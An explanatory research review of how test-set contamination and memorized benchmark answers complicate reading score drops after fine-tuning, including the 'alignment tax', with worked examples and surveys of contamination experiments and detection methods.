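# Reading benchmark drops after fine-tuning when the base model may have memorized the test

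## What a score drop after fine-tuning can mean

Large language models are programs that produce text, and developers train them in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next word, or piece of a word, as well as possible in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has learned many facts and techniques, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning is any further training. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, reason at length or specialize in a field such as medicine.

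There are two main kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. They then had people rank outputs for the same prompt, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the second model rated highly. This fine-tuning took far less computation than pretraining. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

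Developers run benchmarks before and after training to see how it changed a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. For example, MATH has 5,000 competition problems in its test set, GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. After fine-tuning, scores often fall on tests unrelated to the new training, and most researchers conclude that the model has forgotten something or that the drop is a tradeoff for making it safer.

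A score drop after fine-tuning may not mean that the model lost ability if it saw the test during pretraining. Popular benchmarks are on the web, where developers get much of their pretraining text. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents of them, in a model's training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes this from a milder problem, in which the pretraining data contain only the benchmark's practice examples. In its example, a model that has seen 10,000 GSM8K-style questions may answer the next one by "muscle memory", while a model that has seen three would have to reason.

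Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a test item or its answer from training, without solving the item. Inflation is the part of a model's score that comes from contamination and that it would not get on equivalent unseen items. A model can train on a test item without memorizing it. It can also memorize the answer to a problem it could have solved anyway, in which case memorization does not inflate its score.

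In an extreme case, contamination accounts for nearly the whole score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text to which they had added a known number of copies of the MATH test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. Scores fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers.

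### Three histories behind one drop

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly before fine-tuning and 72 after. Of the original 80 correct answers, it worked out 70 and recalled 10 that it could not have worked out. At least three things could explain the drop.

| | Solved by skill | Recalled from training | Right but marked wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 70 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
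| After, if skill fell | 62 | 10 | 0 | 72 |
| After, if recall fell | 70 | 2 | 0 | 72 |
| After, if only the form of the answers changed | 70 | 10 | 8 | 72 |

If skill fell, the model will do worse on new problems of this kind, but if only recall fell, it will solve them as well as before and has just lost eight answers to a public test. Schaeffer and colleagues observed something close to the second case in their small models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on MATH's practice problems improved the models' predictions of the test solutions when the pretraining text held few copies of the test, and worsened them when it held many. They conclude that a drop after SFT "may actually be a positive signal of decontamination". Their models had at most 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they used a single benchmark, so the result shows that this can happen but is little evidence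 of how often it does in large models.

When only the form of the answers changes, the problem is elicitation, which means getting a model to show a skill it has, through the prompt, the answer format or brief training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) read individual answers from models trained heavily on code. Some gave a number where the test required an option letter, and others buried the answer in a block of Python. The grader can also be at fault. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used grading program scored the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions at only about 70%, and they worked with its developers to fix it. Such a bug doesn't distort a before-and-after comparison if the model keeps writing its answers the same way, but fine-tuning very often changes how a model writes.

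*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) offers broader evidence of the same sort. Most of the drop after SFT came from tests where the model has to write out a response, such as code, mathematics and instruction-following. The paper interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning damages the ability to produce valid output more than it damages performance on other tests. This pattern is consistent with a change in the form of the model's answers, but also with weakened skill or the loss of memorized solutions. A long written solution has more steps at which a weakened skill can cause an error or recall of a memorized solution can fail.

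### The usual formula, and what it assumes

Researchers generally put a number on such drops by subtraction. The alignment tax is the fall in general capability scores that comes with training for safety, helpfulness or other desired behaviour. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

$$T = S_0 - S_1$$

where $T$ is the tax, $S_0$ is the model's score on a suite of general tests before safety training, and $S_1$ is its score on the same suite afterwards. For the model above, the tax is 8 points. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) makes the same comparison on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Forgetting, the loss through later training of something the model could do or recall before, usually gets the same treatment: *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting the results of fine-tuning early, subtracts the score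 after a short trial run from the starting score on an unrelated task.

The term *alignment tax* is older than InstructGPT. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Eliezer Yudkowsky. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested for such a tax by comparing models with and without an alignment prompt. The practice of measuring the tax by the drop in scores after fine-tuning comes mainly from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that scores fell on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a sentence-completion test (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced these drops by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

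Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, later defined a "performance tax" in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* as a loss of performance on some capability X, and added that people had so far measured it by the fall in benchmark scores. The definition concerns a capability and the measurement concerns a score. To see what it takes to get from one to the other, write the score as

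$$S = K + M - E$$

where $K$ is the percentage of items the model can solve, $M$ is the inflation from memorized answers, and $E$ is the percentage it gets right in a form that the grader marks wrong. With 0 for before fine-tuning and 1 for after, the drop is

$$S_0 - S_1 = (K_0 - K_1) + (M_0 - M_1) + (E_1 - E_0)$$

Treating the alignment tax, the drop in score after fine-tuning, entirely as lost skill is correct if the scores before and after fine-tuning both measured only skill. But scores can also reflect memorized answers and, on multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses.

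Subtracting the score after fine-tuning from the score before it gives the correct loss of skill even if memorization inflates both scores, as long as it inflates them equally. Suppose skill accounts for 70 points before fine-tuning and 62 after, and recalled answers add 10 points each time. The score falls from 80 to 72, and the 8-point drop matches the loss of skill, although the model has lost 8 of 70 points (11.4% of its skill), not 8 of 80. But equal inflation is a strong assumption, because fine-tuning alters the parameters that store the memorized answers.

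The formula can also understate the loss of skill. A base model that handles the answer format badly starts with a large $E_0$. If fine-tuning fixes the format problem, which adds 7 points, but lost skill takes away 15, the score again drops by 8, just over half the real loss. Harmon and colleagues caution that gains after fine-tuning often reflect better elicitation rather than new knowledge.

Few definitions of the tax account for any of this. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same subtraction but set negative values to zero. They write that this measure "directly attributes the reasoning degradation to the safety-alignment process". Their tests include MATH-500, MMLU and the coding benchmark HumanEval, all of which are public. Sun, Zhang and colleagues are more careful and list other possible sources of the tax, including data curation, refusal calibration and benchmark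 sensitivity, but they don't list memorized test items.

Item-level results don't show whether a model had solved a problem or recalled its answer before fine-tuning. A flip is an item whose result changes between two checkpoints (saved versions of a model). *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that Qwen-2-7B fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on MATH after fine-tuning, a drop of 6.5 points, and attributes this to forgetting. As support, it notes that 9.1% of items flipped from right to wrong, which is more than the drop. But the drop equals the right-to-wrong flips minus the wrong-to-right flips, so the right-to-wrong share is always at least as large as the drop. The difference means that about 2.6% of items flipped from wrong to right. The 9.1% could be problems the model had once solved or answers it had once recalled, since the flips would look the same.

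*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a score rises because the fine-tuning data overlap with the benchmark. No measurement within ordinary training can distinguish this rise from real progress. That requires an outside check, such as withheld variants of the test or items written after the training data were collected. Separating lost memorization from lost ability in a score drop likewise requires a comparison with a test that the model cannot have memorized.

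### What depends on the answer

Ouyang and colleagues write that a safety technique with a high "tax", meaning a large loss of performance, "might not see adoption", and Leike thinks that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning model s1.1-32B safety training with either of two datasets. SafeChain contains long reasoning before each refusal, while DirectRefusal contains only a short fixed thought before it. DirectRefusal cut the model's rate of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, and SafeChain cut it to 30.8%. But the average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.40 to 32.49 with DirectRefusal, and to 56.31 with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues read both drops as lost reasoning ability and conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable.

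On that reading, a developer who wants the safer model gives up 31 points of reasoning ability. The loss would be smaller if the base model had got some of those points by recalling answers. It would also be smaller if the fine-tuned model had learned to think briefly and carried that habit over to mathematics, because a prompt or a little more training might undo it.

Researchers also judge remedies by how many benchmark points they recover. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites safety examples to resemble the target model's own output, and reports reasoning accuracy 30.2% and 21.2% higher than plain SFT on two datasets. Sun, Zhang and colleagues remove the part of each safety update that would interfere with general abilities. In one experiment, the MMLU score fell from 73.50 to 72.00 with plain SFT, but only to 73.21 with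 the remedy. These remedies may well preserve real skill, but a remedy that works by keeping a model close to its earlier state can be expected to preserve memorized answers too, which would also raise its score.

Recall of test items can also mislead a team choosing which checkpoint to release. Suppose one candidate gets 70 points from skill and 10 from recall, and another gets 74 from skill and 2 from recall. The first scores 80 and the second 76, so a team that chooses by benchmark score would release the model that is worse at solving new problems.

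Some drops are much too large to be explained by lost memorization, or occur where memorization is an unlikely explanation, so dismissing them as "only memorization" can miss a real loss of ability. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that a Qwen model fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on medical questions. Lost recall could explain this only if the model could barely do grade-school arithmetic before fine-tuning, though a change in the form of its answers remains possible. The average across benchmarks hid such collapses because 55 combinations of model, training set and benchmark improved and only 30 got worse.

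In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), general capability scores fell by an average of 33.2 points after fine-tuning. One model, fine-tuned on nutrition questions, acknowledged 99.6% of queries that were not about food before fine-tuning and 10.7% after. Acknowledging a query doesn't depend on a memorized answer, so memorization of the test would hardly explain this drop.

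Even proof that a base model had memorized part of a test would not show whether a later drop came from lost skill or forgotten answers. In the table above, the model whose skill fell by the full 8 points had memorized ten answers and retained all ten after fine-tuning.

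## What fine-tuning does to memorized test answers

Outsiders rarely know what was in a developer's pretraining text, so they can't tell how much of a base model's score came from memorized answers. A few research groups have avoided this problem by adding a known number of copies of a benchmark to the pretraining text themselves. Most of them also train a clean model, with the same design and the same training except for the added test items. The difference between the two models' scores is how much memorization inflated the score, apart from chance differences between training runs. Some groups then fine-tuned the models on data without test items to see what happened to the memorized answers.

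Fine-tuning weakened or erased the memorized answers in two of the experiments, but in a third it restored answers that had seemed lost.

### Memorized answers that fine-tuning overwrites

Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained small models with 34 million to 344 million parameters and planted between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test in their training data. The copies replaced an equal amount of web text, so contamination didn't change how much a model trained overall. The researchers mainly measured the loss on the test solutions. Loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens (words or pieces of words), where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a loss of zero means perfect prediction.

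Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of uncontaminated models to estimate the lowest loss such models would approach with unlimited computation. Training on even a single copy of the test took the loss below that estimate. Longer pretraining on fresh web text weakened the effect of the copies.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on MATH's practice problems lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test, had no effect at 10 copies, and raised the loss above 10. The paper attributes this to SFT overwriting memorized solutions. A lightly contaminated model would have little to overwrite, so it would benefit from the practice, while a heavily contaminated one would lose more than it gained. The paper therefore concludes that a drop in benchmark score after SFT can be a sign of decontamination.

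A second measurement is evidence that SFT did not simply damage the models. If it had, their predictions should have got worse on altered and original test problems alike, but loss on the altered versions fell in 14 of 17 conditions.

However, the conclusion is about test accuracy, while the SFT result is about loss on the reference solutions. A model can have a high loss on a reference solution even if it solves the problem correctly in its own words. But in these models, loss and accuracy tracked each other closely at the end of pretraining, at least at low sampling temperatures (settings that make the model mostly choose its most likely tokens), so a higher loss probably meant weaker recall.

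How much weaker depends on the length of the answer. If the loss per token is a constant $\ell$, the probability of reproducing $T$ tokens in a row is

$$P(T) \approx e^{-\ell T}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues use a fuller version, in which the loss also changes along the solution. Their largest and most contaminated model had a loss of about 0.001, which by the simple formula gives an 82% chance of reproducing a 200-token solution. A loss of 0.01 gives 14%, and a loss of 0.05 gives less than 0.01%. But with a loss of 0.05 the model would still produce a memorized one-token answer, such as an option letter, 95% of the time. So fine-tuning that raises the loss slightly could destroy the recall of long worked solutions and leave memorized option letters almost untouched. (The formula assumes that the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A model that always takes the likeliest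 token can tolerate a higher loss.)

A bigger problem for the conclusion is that these models had almost no skill to lose. They solved almost none of the altered problems, so $K$ was about zero and nearly the whole score was $M$. The experiment is good evidence that SFT can remove recall, but it can't show how a drop divides between recall and skill in a model that has plenty of both. The lower loss on altered problems also doesn't prove that the models got better at mathematics, since they may only have learned how MATH solutions are usually worded.

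Schaeffer and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, so nobody knows how much the results would change with a different random seed. The steady trend from low doses to high ones is unlikely to be a fluke, but the exact turning point of 10 copies is less certain. There is no reason to expect the same number with a larger model or more pretraining text.

### A score that fell while the clean twin improved

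In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, a study of programming tasks, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) included the clean twin needed to see both parts of a drop. They pretrained a 150-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on about 160,000 Java functions or 250,000 Python functions. They used six tasks, including translating Java into C# and summarizing Python code in English. For each task, they made a contaminated model, whose pretraining data included the test questions joined to their answers, and a clean one. Pretraining made 20 passes through the data, so the contaminated model was trained on each test item about 20 times. They then fine-tuned both models for 50 passes on the task's own training set, which had up to 100,000 examples. They repeated each experiment five times.

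After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had no statistically significant advantage on any task. This surprised Yang and colleagues, so they tested the same pretrained models without fine-tuning. The contaminated models were ahead on every task, which showed that fine-tuning had removed their advantage.

Yang and colleagues report gaps between the two models, but their figures also let us compare scores before and after fine-tuning. These are the scores for translating Java into C#. Both metrics measure how closely the output matches a reference translation, and CodeBLEU also compares the structure of the code.

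| Model | Metric | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | CrystalBLEU | 34.83 | 30.94 | −3.89 |
| Clean | CrystalBLEU | 21.03 | 30.88 | +9.85 |
| Contaminated | CodeBLEU | 41.48 | 34.04 | −7.44 |
| Clean | CodeBLEU | 10.00 | 33.97 | +23.97 |

Fine-tuning on translation lowered the contaminated model's CrystalBLEU score by 3.89 points, while the same training raised its clean twin's score by 9.85. The contaminated model's inflation fell from 13.80 points to 0.06, so it lost 13.74 points of recall. Subtracting the clean model's 9.85-point gain from that loss gives the observed drop of 3.89. Someone who had only the contaminated model might well conclude, wrongly, that fine-tuning had made it worse at translation.

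The study has twelve such comparisons, with two metrics for each of six tasks. The clean model improved in all twelve, and the contaminated model got worse in five.

This is the clearest demonstration so far that a score can fall while the model gets better at the task, but the conditions were unusual. The clean model had never had to translate anything before fine-tuning, so much of its gain probably came from learning what kind of output the task required. Overlap with a reference is also a poor measure of whether code works. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, as it did for InstructGPT, but here fine-tuning on the largest task processed 5 million examples, counting repeats, compared with 3.2 million in pretraining on Java.

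Yang and colleagues also tried less fine-tuning, with 500 examples and 0 to 50 passes. Up to about 5 passes, the contaminated models kept a significant lead over the clean models in almost every setting. With more passes, the lead gradually disappeared. On most tasks, the scores of both the contaminated and clean models fell at first and then recovered. The clean models had no memorized answers to lose, so their early fall must have had another cause. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had taught the models to continue code, which conflicted with the new tasks until the models had trained for longer.

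They also used two much larger models, LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and StarCoder (15.5 billion), without fine-tuning, to test what kind of exposure matters. Both did significantly better on items whose question and answer appeared together in the pretraining data than on altered versions of those items. The models had no significant advantage when the data contained only the questions, only the answers, or both in separate places. So, at least for code, a test question in the training data is weak evidence of inflation unless its answer is next to it.

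### How further pretraining dilutes memorized answers

Further pretraining, as well as fine-tuning, can weaken a memorized answer. Most test items that get into pretraining text appear long before pretraining ends, and the model then trains on a great deal of other text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the advantage of having seen a test item fades.

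Bordt and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, in the training data. Some questions appeared 4 times, some 12 and some as many as 144, and 10,000 others were held back. They measured inflation as the difference in accuracy between the planted and the held-back questions, so each model served as its own control. This only works if seeing the planted questions doesn't help a model answer the held-back ones. All the benchmarks contained near-duplicate questions, which they had to filter out.

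Inflation grew with the number of copies and the size of the model, and shrank with the amount of training text. When models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies inflated the score by 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. To compare amounts of training across model sizes, Bordt and colleagues measured them in Chinchillas. One Chinchilla is about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount a well-known scaling study recommended, and many recent models train on at least ten times that. Twelve copies gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage at 2 Chinchillas but no detectable advantage at 15.

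In those runs the copies were scattered throughout training. To measure forgetting directly, Bordt and colleagues planted the questions only between the first and second Chinchilla, then trained on clean text. After one more Chinchilla, every number of copies still raised accuracy. After five more, even the questions with 144 copies showed no advantage. But when they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead, forgetting levelled off before it was complete, so new text seems to drive forgetting.

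They also tested a larger open model, OLMo-7B (about 7 billion parameters), that was already well into its pretraining. Training on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After it continued pretraining for 13% of the remaining time, it had lost 87% of that gain. It kept about 2 points on HellaSwag and PiQA, and had no significant advantage on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy.

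Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the contamination experiment as one of ten experiments in a single pretraining run. They trained a version of OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens, or 7 Chinchillas. When copies of the test questions were scattered through training, four copies raised scores by about 1 point and 144 raised them by 19. The model again forgot much of what it had seen early in training, but this time the advantage from 144 copies was still significant after five Chinchillas of clean text. They conclude that the effect of such heavy contamination may never disappear entirely. Questions with four copies also kept a significant advantage, while those with intermediate numbers of copies did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed slightly in difficulty. A one-point gap between two sets of questions may therefore have nothing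 to do with memorization.

None of these models went through fine-tuning, so the results show what a base model is likely to remember when fine-tuning starts. They also suggest that fine-tuning probably couldn't erase memories just by adding more training. Five Chinchillas is about 12 billion tokens even for the 124-million-parameter model. Fine-tuning sets are often thousands of times smaller, and developers commonly go through them several times, which is the kind of repetition that made forgetting stop early in the experiment above.

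The mathematics of training points the same way. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Bordt and colleagues show that the direct contribution of an early update to the final parameters gets multiplied by

$$w = \prod_i (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

where the product runs over all later steps, $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay setting. When $w$ reaches zero, the update that stored a memorized answer has no direct effect left. By this measure, updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's pretraining had decayed to nothing by the end. Now take a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, which are ordinary values. Here $w = (1 - 0.000001)^{1000}$, or about 0.999. Weight decay would leave 99.9% of the stored update in place.

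Forgetting in the experiments was faster than weight decay alone would produce, so fine-tuning may still remove memorized answers. If a short fine-tuning run does remove them, the new updates must be interfering with them. This interference should depend on the fine-tuning data, and practice problems that closely resemble the test seem more likely to cause it than, say, examples of polite refusals. None of these studies tested whether the type of data matters.

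### Answers that come back

Bordt and colleagues call contamination completely forgotten once a model is no more accurate on planted questions than on held-back ones. The model may still contain a trace of the planted answers, and Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found signs of one that fine-tuning could revive.

They started from four base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, and continued pretraining each on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. In the contaminated version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. The clean version left these out. They then trained both versions on the benchmarks' practice problems, separately with SFT and with GRPO. GRPO (group relative policy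 optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that has the model write several answers to each problem, scores them, and makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average. Here the model wrote 16 answers per problem, and simple rules scored them, mainly by checking whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests.

The contaminated model's scores jumped when it was trained on the test items, more on code than on mathematics. Over the next 23 billion training tokens, they fell back to about the level of the clean model, which matches the dilution results. After fine-tuning, however, the contaminated models again scored higher than the clean ones. The gap was more than 2 points for every combination of model and benchmark that Kocyigit and Yildirim report except one (the smallest Qwen after SFT on GSM8K), and it reached about 4 points.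 SFT produced a wider gap than GRPO in most of the models.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then tested whether the extra points were inflation or skill learned from the planted problems. They used two benchmarks that hadn't been planted, GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, and the coding benchmark HumanEval. After SFT, the contaminated models were further ahead on the planted tests but no further ahead on the other two. After GRPO, they had pulled ahead on all four, though by less on the unplanted ones. They conclude that SFT brings back memorized answers, while GRPO also turns the leaked problems into more general skill.

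Subtracting the contaminated model's advantage on GSMPlus from its advantage on GSM8K gives an estimate of pure inflation. This estimate grew with model size after SFT, but after GRPO it shrank with size and even turned negative.

The gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. Kocyigit and Yildirim give 95% confidence intervals and the formula for them. For two models that each solve about half of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the formula gives a margin of 3.8 points either way, and on the 500 problems of MBPP it gives 6.2. Many gaps of 2 to 4 points would fall inside those margins. The formula ignores that both models answered the same questions, so an item-by-item comparison might be more precise. But the intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which could make them too narrow. Two clean models trained on their data in a different order might differ by a point or two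 after fine-tuning. The case for resurfacing therefore rests mainly on nearly all the gaps going in the same direction, which is decent evidence that resurfacing happened but much weaker evidence of how large it was.

The claim about GRPO and general skill is less well supported. GSMPlus problems are edits of GSM8K problems, so a partly memorized GSM8K solution could help with them even if the model has learned nothing new about arithmetic. The gain on HumanEval is harder to explain that way, since HumanEval isn't derived from MBPP. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect it helped that the planted items were of higher quality than the surrounding text and used exactly the same prompt format as the later evaluation.

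That format may also help explain why SFT revived the answers. The planted items, the SFT examples and the final test all present questions the same way, followed by an instruction to think step by step, so SFT may have trained the models to return to the kind of text in which the answers had appeared. GRPO may have revived them in a different way. If only one of the 16 attempts produces a memorized answer, that attempt earns the highest score, and training makes that answer more likely.

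Work on other kinds of memory makes resurfacing more believable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of the internal workings of language models, describes reinforcement learning that activated memorized data when it was supposed to improve reasoning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models reproduced 2.5 to more than 15 times as much text from books as an aligned version of GPT-4o. In many of the experiments, the fine-tuning data came only from a different author, Haruki Murakami. Some of that increase may come from undoing the model's training not to recite books, which would not apply to test answers.

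### Why some experiments find overwriting and others resurfacing

The results look contradictory, but the experiments started from different places.

| Experiment | Recall before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues, more than 10 copies | Strong | SFT on practice problems | Weaker, judging by loss |
| Yang and colleagues, full training set | Strong | SFT for 50 passes | No significant advantage |
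| Yang and colleagues, 500 examples | Strong | SFT for up to 5 passes | Usually still an advantage |
| Kocyigit and Yildirim | Little or none visible | SFT or GRPO on practice problems | Advantage of about 2 to 4 points |

Timing probably explains most of the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues shuffled copies of the test throughout pretraining, and Yang and colleagues included them in each of 20 training passes. In both cases, the models had trained on the answers recently when fine-tuning began, and the base model's score already reflected them, so fine-tuning could reduce the inflation a lot but add little to it. Kocyigit and Yildirim trained on 23 billion tokens of other text after the test copies. By then the inflation was near zero, so fine-tuning could raise it but hardly lower it.

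The number of test copies is consistent with the same explanation, since five is below the point at which SFT began to raise the test loss in Schaeffer and colleagues' models. Below that point, SFT improved predictions of the test, and some of that improvement could have been resurfacing, which the experiment couldn't distinguish from ordinary learning. But the number of copies is a crude measure of dose, because five copies in 25 billion tokens used to further train an already pretrained model are not the same dose as five copies in the entire pretraining data of a small new model.

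Model size is harder to deal with because all the evidence for overwriting comes from models with fewer than 350 million parameters, while the evidence for resurfacing comes from models with 500 million to 4 billion. Bordt and colleagues found that larger models memorize more from the same text. They may well also retain it better during fine-tuning, in which case resurfacing would matter more for the models people use. This is a guess, because frontier models are far larger than any of these.

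Some of the disagreement may come from how each group measured recall. The loss on a reference solution rises as soon as the model becomes less likely to produce that exact wording, while accuracy changes only if the final answer does. A fine-tuned model could therefore lose the memorized wording but keep the memorized answer, which would raise its loss without lowering its accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared one model before and after SFT, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared a contaminated model with a clean one, so both findings could hold for the same pair of models. Suppose the contaminated model falls from 80 to 76 after fine-tuning while the clean one falls from 78 to 70. The contaminated model has lost 4 points, but its lead has grown from 2 points to 6. Of the studies here that used fine-tuning, only Yang and colleagues' gives enough figures to make both comparisons on the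 same scores, and both show that recall fell.

So the most reasonable reading is that fine-tuning tends to weaken answers that were memorized recently and strongly, and can bring back answers that later pretraining has suppressed. This explanation was formed after the results were known. A proper test would plant the same items in a single model, save checkpoints as further pretraining dilutes them, and fine-tune each checkpoint several times with different seeds. None of these studies did that.

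In all three fine-tuning experiments, the researchers trained the model on practice material for the same test they had planted. Most worrying benchmark drops arise differently, for example when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests or answer medical questions and its mathematics score falls. Safety examples contain little that would overwrite a memorized algebra solution or trigger its recall. The experiments don't show whether recall would then stay about the same, which would make the usual subtraction roughly right, or fade along with everything else that the new training disturbs.

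### When returning answers hide a loss of skill

When fine-tuning overwrites memorized test answers, the drop in score overstates how much ability the model lost. Fine-tuning can also make memorized answers resurface, which makes the loss look smaller than it is. This second error is more dangerous because the score may not drop at all, leaving no obvious reason to investigate.

Take a base model that solves 70 of 100 test problems by skill. Its pretraining text contained the test, but so early that recall no longer adds anything to the score. Fine-tuning then costs it 8 points of skill and revives 4 memorized answers to problems that it can't solve. In the notation from earlier, with no change in the form of the answers,

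$$S_0 - S_1 = (70 - 62) + (0 - 4) = 4$$

The reported drop is half the real loss of skill. If the model had lost 4 points of skill, its score would not have changed, and a developer would have reported that the new training had no alignment tax.

The largest gap that Kocyigit and Yildirim found was about four points, with just five copies of the test. That is small compared with the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost after fine-tuning on one safety dataset, but large compared with the drops of a point or two that researchers often use to decide which fine-tuning method preserves ability best. If one method revives more memorized answers than another, it will seem to preserve ability better than it does.

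A contaminated model's drop in score can therefore overstate or understate the skill it lost. In Yang and colleagues' translation task, the score fell although the model had improved, and in the example above, it barely fell although the model had clearly got worse. To tell whether the drop is too large or too small, a researcher needs to know what the base model had memorized, which may not be clear from its score. Just before fine-tuning, Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models scored about the same as their uncontaminated counterparts. Kocyigit and Yildirim recommend checking for contamination again after fine-tuning, since a check based only on the base model's accuracy would have missed it in models trained on the whole test five times.

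## Testing the base model for memorized test items

The ways researchers can look for memorized test items in a base model depend on their access to it. A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for test items. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can compute the probability that the model gives to each token of a test item. With a model behind a commercial service, they often have only the text it produces.

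Finding a test item in the training data proves that the base model was exposed to it, and getting the model to recite the item proves memorization, but neither result measures how much the benchmark score is inflated.

### Searching the training data

The simplest search flags any test item that shares an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words, with the training data. The developer chooses n. OpenAI used 13 for GPT-3, and for GPT-4 it looked for matching strings of 50 characters instead. These searches take little compute, but a famous quotation in a question will match many pages that don't contain the question, and a copy of the question with a few words changed may not match at all.

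People who can't search the training data sometimes search the web for test questions instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) did this for 513 MMLU questions. It flagged a question if more than 30% of its 8-word runs appeared in the top five results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met this criterion. Developers could have trained on those questions, but the search doesn't show whether they did.

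Word matching can't find a training item that poses the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such an item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They searched for duplicates in all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar content. For each test problem, the researchers took the 100 closest matches in each of five training datasets and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate. A stronger model then rechecked the matches judged to be duplicates.

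They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 75.9% of those in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Standard filters would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

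Spiesberger and colleagues describe their duplicate counts as lower bounds, because the search stopped at the closest matches and the first judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate. But the counts could also overstate memorization. With up to 500 candidates per problem, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would give about three quarters of the problems at least one false duplicate. Many MBPP problems are also elementary exercises, such as flattening a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain solutions to them. A model that learned to flatten lists from such code has learned a programming skill that MBPP is supposed to measure.

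Semantic duplicates can still raise scores. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items were duplicates. Fine-tuning on data with that proportion of duplicates of problems from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, raised accuracy on other MuSR problems by 10 to 11 points. In experiments with a higher proportion of duplicates, such gains mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks. However, Olmo 3 scored near chance on the benchmark paired with MuSR, which may have been too hard to show a gain. On MBPP, fine-tuning on exact copies raised scores by 17 points on the copied problems and 9 points on the others. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised scores by 2 points on the problems that had duplicates and 7 points on those that didn't.

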